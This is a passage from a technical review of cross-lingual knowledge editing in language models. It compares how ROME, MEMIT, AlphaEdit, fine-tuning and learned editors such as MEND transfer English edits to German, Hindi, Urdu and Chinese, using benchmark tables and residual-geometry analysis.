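Efficacy obscures this because even an unedited model scores well above zero. The unedited model's scores aren't given alongside these, but ROME's results allow an estimate. ROME's English edits barely changed the balance in Hindi and Urdu, so its efficacy there, just under 50 per cent, must be close to the unedited model's. That makes AlphaEdit's 58.74 per cent in Hindi a gain of about 9 points, and its 54.08 per cent in Urdu a gain of about 7. In Chinese the gain could be up to 24 points over ROME's 33.59 per cent, but ROME's edits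 shifted the balance there slightly away from the new facts, so the unedited model would probably score a little higher than ROME. These estimates are rough because an average shift near zero can conceal individual facts that moved in opposite directions.

The floor also helps explain the oddest result, that ROME's English edits score higher in German than in English. This also happens on ZsRE, where efficacy was 76.12 per cent in English and 82.77 per cent in German. The average shift, however, was 0.94 in English and 0.37 in German, so the edits worked better in English. German efficacy was most likely higher because the model favoured the old answers less strongly in German before the edits.

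The starting point can't fully explain the CounterFact results, because the shift itself was larger in German. The English edits seem to have been unusually weak. When Verma and colleagues made ROME edits in each of the other four languages, the shift in the edited language was between 0.5 and 1.3, compared with 0.24 for English. German edits moved the English answers by 0.88, more than three times as far as the English edits did. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the layer that most raised the probability of the new answer, which does not guarantee that the old answer becomes less likely.

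MEMIT's results are even stranger. Verma and colleagues call the method weak in their setting of 50 edits at a time, but in English its edits were worse than no edit at all. Efficacy was 5.15 per cent, and the average shift of −8.91 means that the old answers became thousands of times more probable relative to the new ones. The paper also gives layers 16–20 for the efficacy scores but layers 24–28 in the list of settings. Both ranges are much later than the layers 4–8 that Wei and colleagues used, and MEMIT had no such trouble in English in CLM-Bench, so we can learn little about MEMIT in general from these results.

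The researchers made the edits using only English, but for both MEMIT and AlphaEdit they chose the layers that worked best on average in the four other languages. AlphaEdit's scores outside English are therefore a little optimistic for an engineer who has only the English fact.

On Gemma-3-4B, a smaller model from Google, AlphaEdit's edits appear to carry across languages extremely well, but a badly damaged model could produce the same figures. English edits to CounterFact facts shifted the balance from the true answer toward the false one by 13.81 in English, 9.85 in Urdu and 6.06 in Chinese. Urdu edits shifted it by 12.79 in English but only 1.91 in Urdu, and it is hard to believe that an edit would work far better in another language than in its own. Before an edit, the true answer is usually much more probable than the false one. If the edits wreck the model's memory of both, that gap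 closes and the shift comes out positive. Locality scores for the same edits would help to separate the two explanations.

### Language family or script

Wei and colleagues found a similar contrast between near and distant languages with MLaKE, their five-language benchmark. Edits transferred best among English, German and French, and much less well from those three into Chinese and Japanese. Transfer between Chinese and Japanese, which are unrelated but share many characters, fell in between. Wei and colleagues attribute the pattern to language families.

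Some of the weak transfer occurred simply because many edits failed even in the language in which they were made, so there was nothing to transfer. The table gives MEMIT's accuracy when Wei and colleagues edited facts in batches of 100 and tested them in the same language, along with the average number of tokens each model needs for a subject's name.

| Language | Vicuna-7B, tokens per subject | Vicuna-7B, accuracy | Qwen1.5-7B, tokens per subject | Qwen1.5-7B, accuracy |
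|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.04 | 60.73% | 3.74 | 75.47% |
| French | 4.51 | 44.22% | 4.29 | 51.12% |
| German | 4.34 | 23.79% | 4.14 | 59.51% |
| Japanese | 9.72 | 4.94% | 6.27 | 20.24% |
| Chinese | 11.77 | 3.73% | 5.17 | 43.38% |

Chinese edits to Vicuna reached only 3.73 per cent accuracy in Chinese itself, so they could not have shown much transfer to any other language. Wei and colleagues suggest that long token sequences are part of the cause. These methods read the key at the last token of a name, and that token carries less information about the name when there are twelve of them. The figures for Chinese and Japanese fit this explanation, but it doesn't account for the gap between French and German on Vicuna, where the token counts are nearly equal. Qwen also gave more correct Chinese answers than Vicuna before editing (57.00 against 36.94 per cent).

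The containment test may also inflate scores for the European languages, because many of MLaKE's answers are names of people and places. A name such as "Carl Sagan" is the same string in English, French and German, so a model that had only learned to produce that string would get credit in all three languages, but not in Chinese or Japanese.

Hindi and Urdu are a useful test of the family explanation. Both are Indo-European, like English, yet ROME's English edits barely changed answers in either. They are also very close to each other in grammar and everyday vocabulary, but Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in a form of the Arabic script. In Verma and colleagues' ROME results for Llama-3.1-8B, a Hindi edit shifted Urdu answers only 4 to 6 per cent as much as an Urdu edit did, and an Urdu edit shifted Hindi answers 7 to 10 per cent as much as a Hindi edit did. The figure for English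 edits tested in German was about 30 per cent.

This suggests that a shared script helps transfer more than a shared language family does. Ifergan and colleagues also found stronger transfer between languages with the same script. AlphaEdit's results complicate the comparison, because its Hindi edits moved Urdu answers by 0.71 on CounterFact, slightly more than its Urdu edits did. But its Chinese edits also moved Urdu answers by 0.71, so the edits seem more likely to have disturbed the model's Urdu in general than to have carried a fact between closely related languages.

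### Editing in several languages at once

If an edit made in one language doesn't carry over to another, an engineer can edit the fact in both. Hu and colleagues did this with 1,000 facts, giving each method the Chinese and English versions together. The table compares the results with those from editing in one language. Each score measures reliability in the language named.

| Model and method | Chinese, after Chinese edits only | Chinese, after both | English, after English edits only | English, after both |
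|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, MEMIT | 63.21% | 63.21% | 75.47% | 72.73% |
| Qwen2-7B, MEMIT | 67.56% | 63.92% | 80.69% | 82.13% |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 6.99% | 6.73% | 57.74% | 55.39% |
| Qwen2-7B, AlphaEdit | 16.91% | 10.23% | 75.77% | 54.08% |
| Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit | 1.85% | 1.05% | 64.98% | 19.58% |

Editing in both languages works with MEMIT on Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B, and each language scores close to what it would have scored if edited alone. There may be a benefit in smaller batches. With ten facts on Llama3-8B, Chinese reliability was 94.17 per cent after editing in both languages and 73.00 per cent after editing in Chinese alone, though two facts could account for a difference of that size. The advantage was under 3 points with 100 facts and disappeared with 1,000.

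In the other rows, the edits in the two languages interfere with each other. On Mistral-7B, Chinese edits destroy the model's Chinese, and adding English edits doesn't repair it. Chinese reliability was 33.85 per cent after English edits alone, so adding Chinese edits made the Chinese answers worse. With AlphaEdit, reliability falls in both languages. On Llama3-8B, adding the Chinese edits cut its English reliability from 64.98 to 19.58 per cent.

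Hu and colleagues also found that the weight change for both languages together is very nearly the sum of the two separate changes. An engineer could therefore compute the edits separately and add them with much the same result, but the sum would include whatever damage each edit does. Lee and colleagues' 2026 work concerns methods of merging edits, and Verma and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal that uses null-space constraints to keep edits in different languages from interfering. Both approaches address the conflict between edits, but they still need a version of the fact in every language the engineer wants to change.

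## Why the weight change misses other languages

An English edit has little effect on a Chinese question, even though both languages pass through the same weights. Verma and colleagues derived an explanation for ROME that is exact for the one matrix it changes, and extended it to MEMIT and AlphaEdit. An edit can miss either because the Chinese question produces a key that barely triggers the change, or because the change pushes the layer's output in a direction that doesn't help the model reach the Chinese answer.

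### What the edit delivers and what the other language needs

Let $k_1$ be the key for "medieval Europe" and $k_2$ the key for 中世纪欧洲. After ROME's English edit, the matrix $\hat{W}$ adds only a multiple of the English residual $r_1$ to its output at $k_2$:

$$\hat{W}k_2 = Wk_2 + \alpha r_1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_2}{k_1^\top C^{-1} k_1}$$

Verma and colleagues call $\alpha$ the key-space propagation scalar. It is 1 when the two keys are identical. In the earlier toy case, it is 0.2 for a key of $(1, 0)$.

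To find out what the Chinese question needed, they make a second ROME edit, this time in Chinese, and take its residual $r_2$ as the standard. The English edit then falls short by $g = r_2 - \alpha r_1$. Some of $r_2$ lies along the English residual and the rest, $r_2^\perp$, is at right angles to it:

$$r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^\perp, \qquad \gamma = \frac{r_2 \cdot r_1}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

Substituting this into $g$ and dividing by the squared length of $r_1$ gives

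$$\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\|r_2^\perp\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}$$

The term $(\gamma - \alpha)^2$ is the *parallel mismatch*, which arises when the edit pushes in a useful direction by the wrong amount. The other term is the *orthogonal mismatch*, which no multiple of the English residual can reduce.

For English edits to Llama-3.1-8B at layer 20, the averages for Hindi are $\alpha = 0.025$, $\gamma = 0.231$ and an orthogonal part of 0.901, so

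$$(0.231 - 0.025)^2 + 0.901^2 \approx 0.04 + 0.81 = 0.85$$

The last three columns of the table apply the identity to the published averages. They are only an illustration, because putting averages into a formula with squares does not give the average gap. Two useful comparisons are no edit, where $\alpha$ is zero, and the best possible case, where $\alpha$ equals $\gamma$.

| Target language | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | Orthogonal part | Squared gap, no edit | Squared gap, English edit | Squared gap, best $\alpha$ |
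|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.470 | 0.913 | 1.05 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.231 | 0.901 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.197 | 0.882 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.297 | 0.966 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The English edit closes about 15 per cent of the squared gap in German and about 1 per cent in Hindi. Even with the best possible $\alpha$, it would close only about 20 per cent in German and 6 per cent in Hindi. On these figures, fixing the weak keys would help, but most of the gap would remain.

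### How much of the edit reaches another language's key

German keys respond most strongly to English edits around layer 12, where $\alpha$ reaches about 0.4. For Hindi and Urdu keys, $\alpha$ stays below 0.08 at every layer, and for Chinese keys it is slightly higher. In Gemma-3-4B, the languages rank in the same order, but $\alpha$ is generally lower.

Verma and colleagues attribute this order to sentence structure. English and Chinese put the verb before the object, while Hindi and Urdu put it after. This explanation is hard to reconcile with how ROME computes a key, because the calculation uses only random text followed by the subject, not the question's verb or object. Word order may still have influenced how the model arranged its keys during training, but the name, its script and the tokens it breaks into seem a more direct explanation.

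Editing facts in batches also causes interference between them. When MEMIT writes 50 facts together, a Hindi key retrieves a multiple of its own fact's residual plus multiples of the other 49. Verma and colleagues define the interference ratio as the overall size of the unwanted multiples divided by that of the wanted ones. If a key responded equally strongly to all 50 facts, the ratio would be $\sqrt{49} = 7$. It is 4 to 5 for German and 8 to 20 for Hindi and Urdu. When the ratio is above 7, a Hindi question about medieval Europe typically gets less of the medieval edit than of some unrelated edit in the same batch.

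AlphaEdit's projection doesn't solve either problem. Interference remains much higher for the distant languages than for German. And because the projection acts on keys, it cannot turn a residual towards the direction required for Hindi.

### Whether a different layer would help

Layer 20 might be a bad place to compare residuals. To check, Verma and colleagues took 82 facts, measured the orthogonal part at seven layers from 4 to 28, and kept the lowest value for each fact and language. An engineer could not choose the layer this way in practice, because it requires the target-language edit.

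| Target language | Orthogonal part at layer 20 | At the best layer for each fact |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.864 | 0.774 |
| Hindi | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| Urdu | 0.872 | 0.775 |
| Chinese | 0.933 | 0.795 |

Picking the lowest of seven noisy measurements would lower the figure somewhat even if all layers were equally good, so 0.77 to 0.80 is a generous estimate. No single layer suited most facts, either. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from layer 4 to layer 24, and the most common one was best for only 27 of the 82 facts.

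Answer length doesn't explain the mismatch either. Across 382 facts with answers of 1 to 16 tokens, the orthogonal part was no smaller for long answers. In Chinese, it rose from 0.892 for single-token answers to 0.972 for answers of five tokens or more.

### Predicting one residual from another

An engineer might still hope to convert the English residual into the Hindi one by some general rule learned from other facts. Let $f$ be any such rule. Verma and colleagues prove that its average squared error has a lower limit:

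$$\mathbb{E}\,\|r_2 - \alpha f(r_1)\|^2 \;\ge\; \eta \,\mathrm{Var}(r_2), \qquad \eta = 1 - R^2$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of the variation in target-language residuals that the best possible predictor could explain from $r_1$ and $\alpha$. The remaining share, $\eta$, is called the private fraction.

Nobody knows the best predictor, so they trained three ordinary ones on English residuals: a linear model, a small neural network and a method that averages the nearest known examples. At layer 20, the most variance any of them explained was 3.6 per cent for German, 2.8 per cent for Chinese, 1.2 per cent for Hindi and 0.8 per cent for Urdu. Predictions improved in later layers, but the highest figure was only 8.4 per cent, for German at layer 28.

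These figures are surprisingly low given the overlap in the layer-20 averages. With $\gamma$ at 0.470, multiplying each English residual by 0.47 should account for about a fifth of the squared length of the German one. The discrepancy may arise because $R^2$ measures variation around the average residual and so ignores anything all the residuals share. In that case, much of the overlap between English and German is the same for every edit and carries no information about the particular fact. Alternatively, the predictors may have missed something, because Verma and colleagues compressed each residual from 4,096 numbers to at most 100 before fitting the predictors. The true limit would then be less severe than their estimate.

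The limit also applies only to rules that start from the English residual. A correction that used the translated question, the target-language key or the language's identity could do better. But an engineer who has a translated question can probably get a translated answer too, and could then edit the model in Hindi directly.

### Training the model to align its languages

If mismatched keys were the main obstacle, making them more alike across languages before the edit should help. Verma and colleagues trained layers 16 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B on up to 2,000 parallel facts. The training objective favoured making the model's internal state at the end of a subject's name closer to its state for the same subject in another language than to its states for other subjects. They mixed in ordinary Wikipedia text to protect the model's general abilities, then repeated the English ROME edits at layer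 20.

The table gives efficacy and the average shift on CounterFact, measured as before.

| Target language | $\alpha$ before training | $\alpha$ after | Efficacy before | Efficacy after | Shift before | Shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 72.62% | 61.17% | 0.38 | 1.18 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 49.61% | 50.19% | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 46.70% | 59.22% | −0.03 | 0.06 |
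| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 33.59% | 39.51% | −0.20 | −0.15 |

The keys became far more alike in every language, yet efficacy in German fell by more than 11 points. Verma and colleagues conclude that better keys are necessary for transfer but not sufficient.

The German result is weaker support for this than it seems. Before the training, an English edit multiplied the ratio of new to old answer in German by about 1.5. Afterwards it multiplied the ratio by about 3.3, so the edits had become stronger. Efficacy probably fell because the training itself had lowered the ratio before any edit was made. In Urdu the opposite seems to have happened. Efficacy rose by 12.5 points, but the edits multiplied the ratio by only 1.06, so most of the gain must have come from a higher ratio before the edits.

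Hindi is better evidence for a mismatch in direction. The share of the English residual that reached the Hindi key rose from 2.5 per cent to about 62 per cent, but the balance between the new and old answers in Hindi did not move. Meanwhile, the English edits became much more effective in English, where the shift rose from 0.24 to 1.45. The part of the edit that reached Hindi must therefore have been largely ineffective.

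The geometric gap predicts these results poorly. In the identity, the gap is smallest when $\alpha = \gamma$, and training pushed $\alpha$ well past that point. For Hindi, the new averages are $\alpha = 0.618$, $\gamma = 0.261$ and an orthogonal part of 0.952, so the squared gap rose from 0.85 to 1.03. The gap also grew in Urdu and Chinese. The shift still improved very slightly in all three languages, although a larger gap should have made transfer worse.

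The training also lowered accuracy on XNLI, a multilingual test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, by 4 to 8 points in every language. In Urdu, accuracy fell from 45 to 37 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three options. The results were worse for Gemma-3-4B. Alignment lowered ROME's efficacy in 14 of the 15 combinations of language and layer, and when training continued too long, the model's ability to predict Urdu text collapsed.

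The objective also applied only to the states that form the keys and did nothing directly to bring the residuals together. The experiment therefore leaves open whether different training could reduce the orthogonal mismatch.

### The gap and the model's answers

Verma and colleagues tested more directly whether the gap predicts failure. For each fact, they measured how much a native edit and an English edit each raised the probability of the new answer, and called the difference (on a logarithmic scale) the transfer penalty. Across layers 12 to 24, the rank correlation between the size of the gap and the penalty was 0.22 for German, 0.20 for Urdu, 0.12 for Hindi and 0.11 for Chinese. These correlations are reliably above zero but very weak. The linear correlations are lower, at 0.10 to 0.18, so the gap would account for only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in the penalty.

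Their own approximation explains why. If $u$ is the direction at the edited layer that most increases the new answer's probability, the penalty is roughly

$$\mathcal{P} \approx u \cdot g$$

Only the part of the gap that lies along $u$ affects the penalty. A large gap at right angles to $u$ would barely change it, so Verma and colleagues claim only an upper limit.

The native residual $r_2$ is only one of many that would work in the other language. ROME's search adjusts 4,096 numbers until 工业制造 becomes a likely answer, and many different settings would do that. An English edit could therefore be far from $r_2$ and still produce the right Chinese answer. The mismatch shows only that an English edit does not reproduce the native edit, not that it cannot work.

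### Two wordings in the same language

If residuals depend so much on the details of the search, two English wordings of one fact might also have different residuals. Verma and colleagues tested this with 21 facts that can be stated in either order, such as "The capital of X is Y" and "Y is the capital of X". They compared the residual for each original English sentence with the residuals for an English paraphrase, the inverted English sentence and four translations. The angles in the table follow from the averages in the other two columns.

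| Compared with the original English prompt | $\gamma$ | Orthogonal part | Angle between residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.718 | 52° |
| English inversion | 0.522 | 0.829 | 58° |
| German translation | 0.591 | 0.826 | 54° |
| Chinese translation | 0.400 | 1.031 | 69° |
| Hindi translation | 0.229 | 0.941 | 76° |
| Urdu translation | 0.190 | 0.920 | 78° |

A paraphrase in the same language has an orthogonal part of 0.718, so most of the mismatch in the cross-lingual figures would exist even without a change of language. German is no further from the original than an inverted English sentence. By this measure, an English edit fails to match a German one for much the same reason it fails to match a reworded English one.

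Hindi, Urdu and Chinese do differ more. Their orthogonal parts are on average 0.246 larger than the paraphrase's (95 per cent confidence interval 0.177 to 0.322). Inverting the sentence in English produces a little under half of that increase. The exact share is uncertain because the sample has only 21 facts, all about relations that can be inverted.

Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always within a couple of degrees of a right angle. The Hindi and Urdu residuals are only 76 to 78 degrees from the English ones, so the two sets have something in common, which could be the fact itself or a component that every edit shares.

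Geometry does not fully explain why edits fail to carry over, even within English. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that ROME fails tests of symmetry and synonymy, which check whether an edited model applies the new fact to the inverted statement or to a synonym. They conclude that ROME changes associations between tokens only superficially. Edits may therefore fail in other languages partly because they are tied to particular wording, which changes more in translation than in an English paraphrase.

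### Nearly orthogonal edits

Hu and colleagues had already compared Chinese and English edits in another way, by treating the whole weight change that MEMIT makes to layer 12 of Llama3-8B as a single long vector. The cosine between the Chinese and English changes was between 0.027 and 0.042 for batches of 1 to 1,000 facts, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. They conclude that the model stores its knowledge of the two languages in "disjoint subspaces".

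A cosine this small is weak evidence for separate storage. Because a single-fact edit is a column (the residual) times a row (from the key), the cosine between two such edits is the product of two smaller comparisons:

$$\cos(\Delta W_1, \Delta W_2) = \cos(r_1, r_2)\,\cos(C^{-1}k_1, C^{-1}k_2)$$

If the residuals had a cosine of 0.3 and the rows a cosine of 0.1, the edits would have a cosine of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is in the range that Hu and colleagues found. So the residuals can overlap considerably even when the complete edits look almost unrelated.

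Two edits in the same language could easily have a cosine similarity as low. Suppose an engineer teaches a model that Canada's capital is Toronto, once through the subject "Canada" and once through the subject "Toronto". Both edits are in English and express the same fact, but the subjects have different keys, so the cosine between the weight changes would probably be close to zero. That would not show that the model has two separate stores for Canadian geography in English. Hu and colleagues compared Chinese edits only with English ones, so there is no same-language figure to compare with theirs.

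Their other measurements support disjoint storage less than they suggest. They report a relative error above 1.40 between Chinese and English edits, but any two perpendicular vectors of equal length have a relative error of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so this only repeats the cosine result. They also compared lists of the neurons that each edit changes most. The overlap index, which is the number of shared neurons divided by the number of distinct neurons across both lists, stayed below 0.32. An index near 0.32 means that about half of each list is shared, and their appendix reports an overlap of around 50 per cent at layer 12. If each list holds the top 5 per cent of neurons, as in their tests of mixed edits, two random lists would share only about 5 per cent of their entries.

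Hu and colleagues found that a joint edit in both languages is nearly the sum of the separate ones, with a cosine above 0.976 and a relative error below 0.23. They treat this additivity as further evidence that the languages are independent, but it adds little to what the weak interaction between keys already shows, because it largely follows from MEMIT's formula. If the English and Chinese keys barely interact through $C^{-1}$, the solution for both sets of facts splits into the two separate solutions. The same would happen with two batches of unrelated English facts.

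One measurement by Hu and colleagues seems to contradict additivity. The main directions of the mixed edit and of the sum were 63 degrees apart for a single fact, but 12 degrees apart for 1,000 facts. The larger angle is probably an artefact, because they compared ten directions from each matrix, while an edit of one fact in two languages has only two meaningful directions and the other eight are arbitrary.

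### Where an edit writes and where a fact is stored

This geometry describes the layer that an editing method changes, but the model may keep the original fact somewhere else. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, work better at the layers where tracing finds the fact. They traced each of 652 English facts that the model got right, with the noise-and-restore technique that ROME originally used to choose a layer, and then edited the facts at various layers.

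At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger traces there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

That comparison is less decisive than it sounds, because ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation was between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, fine-tuning and several other versions of the task. The choice of layer then explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added no more than 3.2 percentage points.

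They suggest that an edit overrides the old fact without replacing it. A transformer builds up information about a subject over many layers, and a strong enough signal written at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

If that is right, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the signals needed to override an answer at one layer, in English and in Hindi respectively. They could point in different directions even if the model drew on one shared record for both languages, since each has to steer the remaining layers towards a different string of words. They could also differ because the records are separate. We cannot tell which is the case from the residuals alone, and Verma and colleagues say that their results do not rule out shared representations.

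A later experiment on truthfulness supports the same conclusion. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to make the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful by changing the output of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With a simple intervention, the heads that a standard search had linked to truthfulness worked much better than random ones. When Wang and Veitch optimised the intervention for each set of heads, random sets often worked just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as training across the whole model. Truthfulness is much broader than a single fact, but the result shows that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores what was edited.

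Hase and colleagues also tested erasure, in which they changed the weights to make the true answer as improbable as possible. This is closer to deletion than writing a new answer is, and they expected that a fact's location might matter more for removing it than for replacing it. Tracing was no better at predicting which layer would work for erasure. Their score measured only how far the probability of the true answer fell in English, so it could not show whether the fact was still stored elsewhere in the model.

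## Fine-tuning and learned editors

Fine-tuning applies the model's original training procedure to a handful of new examples. It adjusts the weights a little at a time until the new answer becomes likely, whereas ROME solves for the least disruptive way to write a fact at one layer. Hypernetwork methods start from the same training signal as fine-tuning but pass it through a second network, which has learned from many practice edits how to turn that signal into a better weight change.

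### What a training step changes

To fine-tune the medieval edit, an engineer computes a loss, which is small when the model gives the new answer a high probability, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers it fastest:

$$L(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(a \mid q), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $q$ is the English question, $a$ is "industrial manufacturing", $\theta$ is the weights and $\eta$ is the step size. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including those in the attention blocks, which ROME does not edit.

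Within a single MLP matrix, a training step looks surprisingly like a ROME edit. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Language Anisotropic Cross-Lingual Model Editing*, make use of the fact that the gradient for such a matrix is the product of two vectors. For one token with key $k$, the change is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta k^\top$$

where $\delta$ measures how the loss responds to each number in the layer's output. ROME's change has the same form but uses $C^{-1}k$ in place of $k$ to protect existing keys, a correction that a plain training step lacks. In the earlier toy case, the key $(1,0)$ received only 0.2 of ROME's change, but it would receive 0.5 from a training step. A real step adds up many such changes across tokens and layers, so this calculation can't predict the effect on a Chinese question. But it suggests that fine-tuning does less to contain an edit, whether the edit would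 spread to another language or to an unrelated fact.

The loss depends only on the English answer. Two edited models that both give "industrial manufacturing" a probability of 99 per cent have the same loss, even if one answers 工业制造 in Chinese and the other still answers 庄园经济. The training signal also fades as the English answer improves. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, the signal at the model's output is proportional to $1-p$, so at 99 per cent it is close to zero, even if the Chinese answer has barely changed. Any change in Chinese is a side effect of updating weights that both languages use. ROME's search for a value has the same limitation.

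The loss also ignores unrelated questions, so engineers often restrict how far the weights can move. In *constrained fine-tuning*, no single weight may move by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_i |\theta'_i - \theta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

A tight limit protects other facts but may prevent the model from learning the new one. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes the original matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer uses $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed multiplier. For the MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA with a rank of 32 trains about 1 per cent as many parameters as the matrix contains. Neither restriction takes other languages into account, and *Donors and Recipients* (2025) describes the spread of such updates across tasks and languages as under-explored.

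### Networks that learn to edit

KnowledgeEditor (2021) and MEND (2022) train a hypernetwork to improve on the raw gradient. The main obstacle is size. For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, the gradient has about 590,000 entries, and a single full matrix that converted one such gradient into another would need about 350 billion weights. Because the gradient for one token is a product of two vectors, a hypernetwork $g$ can rewrite the two vectors and multiply them back together:

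$$(\tilde{k}, \tilde{\delta}) = g(k, \delta), \qquad \Delta W = -\eta\,\tilde{\delta}\tilde{k}^\top$$

The hypernetwork learns from practice edits. After each one, the engineer scores the edited model, with weights $\theta'$, using two losses:

$$L_{\text{rel}} = -\log P_{\theta'}(a \mid q), \qquad L_{\text{loc}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid z)\,\|\,P_{\theta}(\cdot \mid z)\big)$$

The first loss term is low when the edit has worked. The second measures how far the edit has moved the model's predictions for an unrelated question $z$. The gradient of their weighted sum passes back through the edited model into the hypernetwork $g$, and training updates only $g$. After training, each edit requires only the gradient for the new fact and one pass through $g$.

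This gives unrelated answers some protection, which plain fine-tuning does not. But if every practice question is in English, the losses don't measure how edits affect answers in Chinese. Xu and colleagues instead chose the languages at random. For example, they might make a practice edit from an English question, then compute the first loss on its Chinese version and the second on an unrelated French question. This teaches the editor to make English edits that also work in Chinese.

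When they later edited a new fact, they gave it to the editor only in English, and the fact's subject had not appeared in the editor's training data. The method therefore meets Verma and colleagues' condition for propagation.

### The gain from parallel data

Xu and colleagues tested these editors on multilingual BERT. They made the edits in English and asked questions in every language of two datasets, mLAMA (facts in 53 languages) and XNLI (the inference test described earlier, in 15 languages). They also tested Editable Training, a 2020 method that prepares the model itself so that ordinary gradient steps make better edits. In the table, "edited" is the percentage of questions about the edited item that got the desired answer, and "kept" is the percentage of unrelated predictions that stayed the same.

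| Method | Editor's training languages | mLAMA, edited | mLAMA, kept | XNLI, edited | XNLI, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | 21.94% | 55.69% | 47.53% | 98.24% |
| Editable Training | English | 51.13% | 17.33% | 71.02% | 95.24% |
| Editable Training | all | 99.78% | 24.45% | 89.45% | 93.04% |
| KnowledgeEditor | English | 37.18% | 50.19% | 69.96% | 96.79% |
| KnowledgeEditor | all | 64.69% | 53.00% | 86.20% | 95.08% |
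| MEND | English | 24.76% | 61.09% | 84.90% | 94.87% |
| MEND | all | 99.58% | 75.76% | 98.16% | 97.75% |

On facts, MEND trained only in English did barely better than fine-tuning. Training it on parallel sentences raised its accuracy from about 25 to nearly 100 per cent and preserved more unrelated answers. Editable Training reached the same accuracy but changed three quarters of the unrelated predictions. A model could therefore score highly by giving the new answer to almost everything. MEND's result is more convincing, though it still changed about a quarter of the unrelated predictions.

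The mLAMA test is easier than it looks because the model has to recognise the subject in many languages but doesn't have to translate the answer, which stays in the language of the edit. In the medieval example, the edit would succeed if the model completed the Chinese sentence with the English words "industrial manufacturing". Bi-ZsRE would score that reply zero. XNLI avoids this problem because its three labels are the same in every language, but it tests classification rather than facts. Its scores also start above zero before any edit, since a model that mislabels an English sentence pair may already label the French version correctly.

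The results come from a small model that fills in blanks, and each edit was applied separately to the original weights. But they show that a weight change computed from English alone can take effect in dozens of languages if the editor is trained to achieve this. This is consistent with Verma and colleagues' finding that English residuals hardly predict those of other languages, because an edit can work in another language without matching the edit computed from that language.

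Xu and colleagues then gave the editor a separate set of learned multipliers for each editing language, so that it could emphasise different parts of the gradient. With edits in all 53 languages, the multipliers raised KnowledgeEditor's accuracy on mLAMA from 47.30 to 55.91 per cent, but MEND's only from 94.83 to 96.12 per cent. Parallel data mattered much more, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to obtain for facts, because names are harder to translate reliably than ordinary sentences.

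### Early results on generative models

Script also seems to matter. *Cross-lingual Editing in Multilingual Language Models* (Beniwal, D and Singh, 2024) tested editing methods on multilingual BERT, XLM-RoBERTa and the generative model BLOOM. It covered English, French and Spanish, which share the Latin script, and Hindi, Gujarati and Bengali, which have related Indic scripts. The methods struggled mainly when an edit had to cross from one group to the other. All six languages are Indo-European, so a shared language family was not enough for edits to transfer well. But the Indic languages are also more closely related to one another than to English, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of script from that of ancestry.

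Bi-ZsRE includes constrained fine-tuning on four generative models from 2023. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for English edits. All scores are exact match except those for Chinese paraphrases, which are F1.

| Model | Edited English questions | Chinese paraphrases (F1) | Unrelated English answers | Unrelated Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-LLaMA-Plus-7B | 0.77% | 22.08 | 70.11% | 47.44% |
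| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 5.98% | 20.24 | 55.06% | 32.11% |
| Baichuan-7B | 13.11% | 20.79 | 83.12% | 64.71% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 0.48% | 24.76 | 78.50% | 61.43% |

Most of these edits failed in English, so they can't show how well fine-tuned edits carry over to other languages. On Baichuan-7B, the score on Chinese paraphrases is only about a point above the estimated floor of 19.69. Wang and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their cross-lingual comparison for this reason. They ran every method at the default settings of a software library, and different settings might have produced edits that worked.

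The failed edits still damaged unrelated answers, and on all four models they did more damage in Chinese than in English, even though the edits were in English. Part of that gap may come from the longer Chinese answers, which are harder to match exactly. But length can't explain most of it, because MEMIT's English edits left more than 90 per cent of the unrelated Chinese answers intact on every model.

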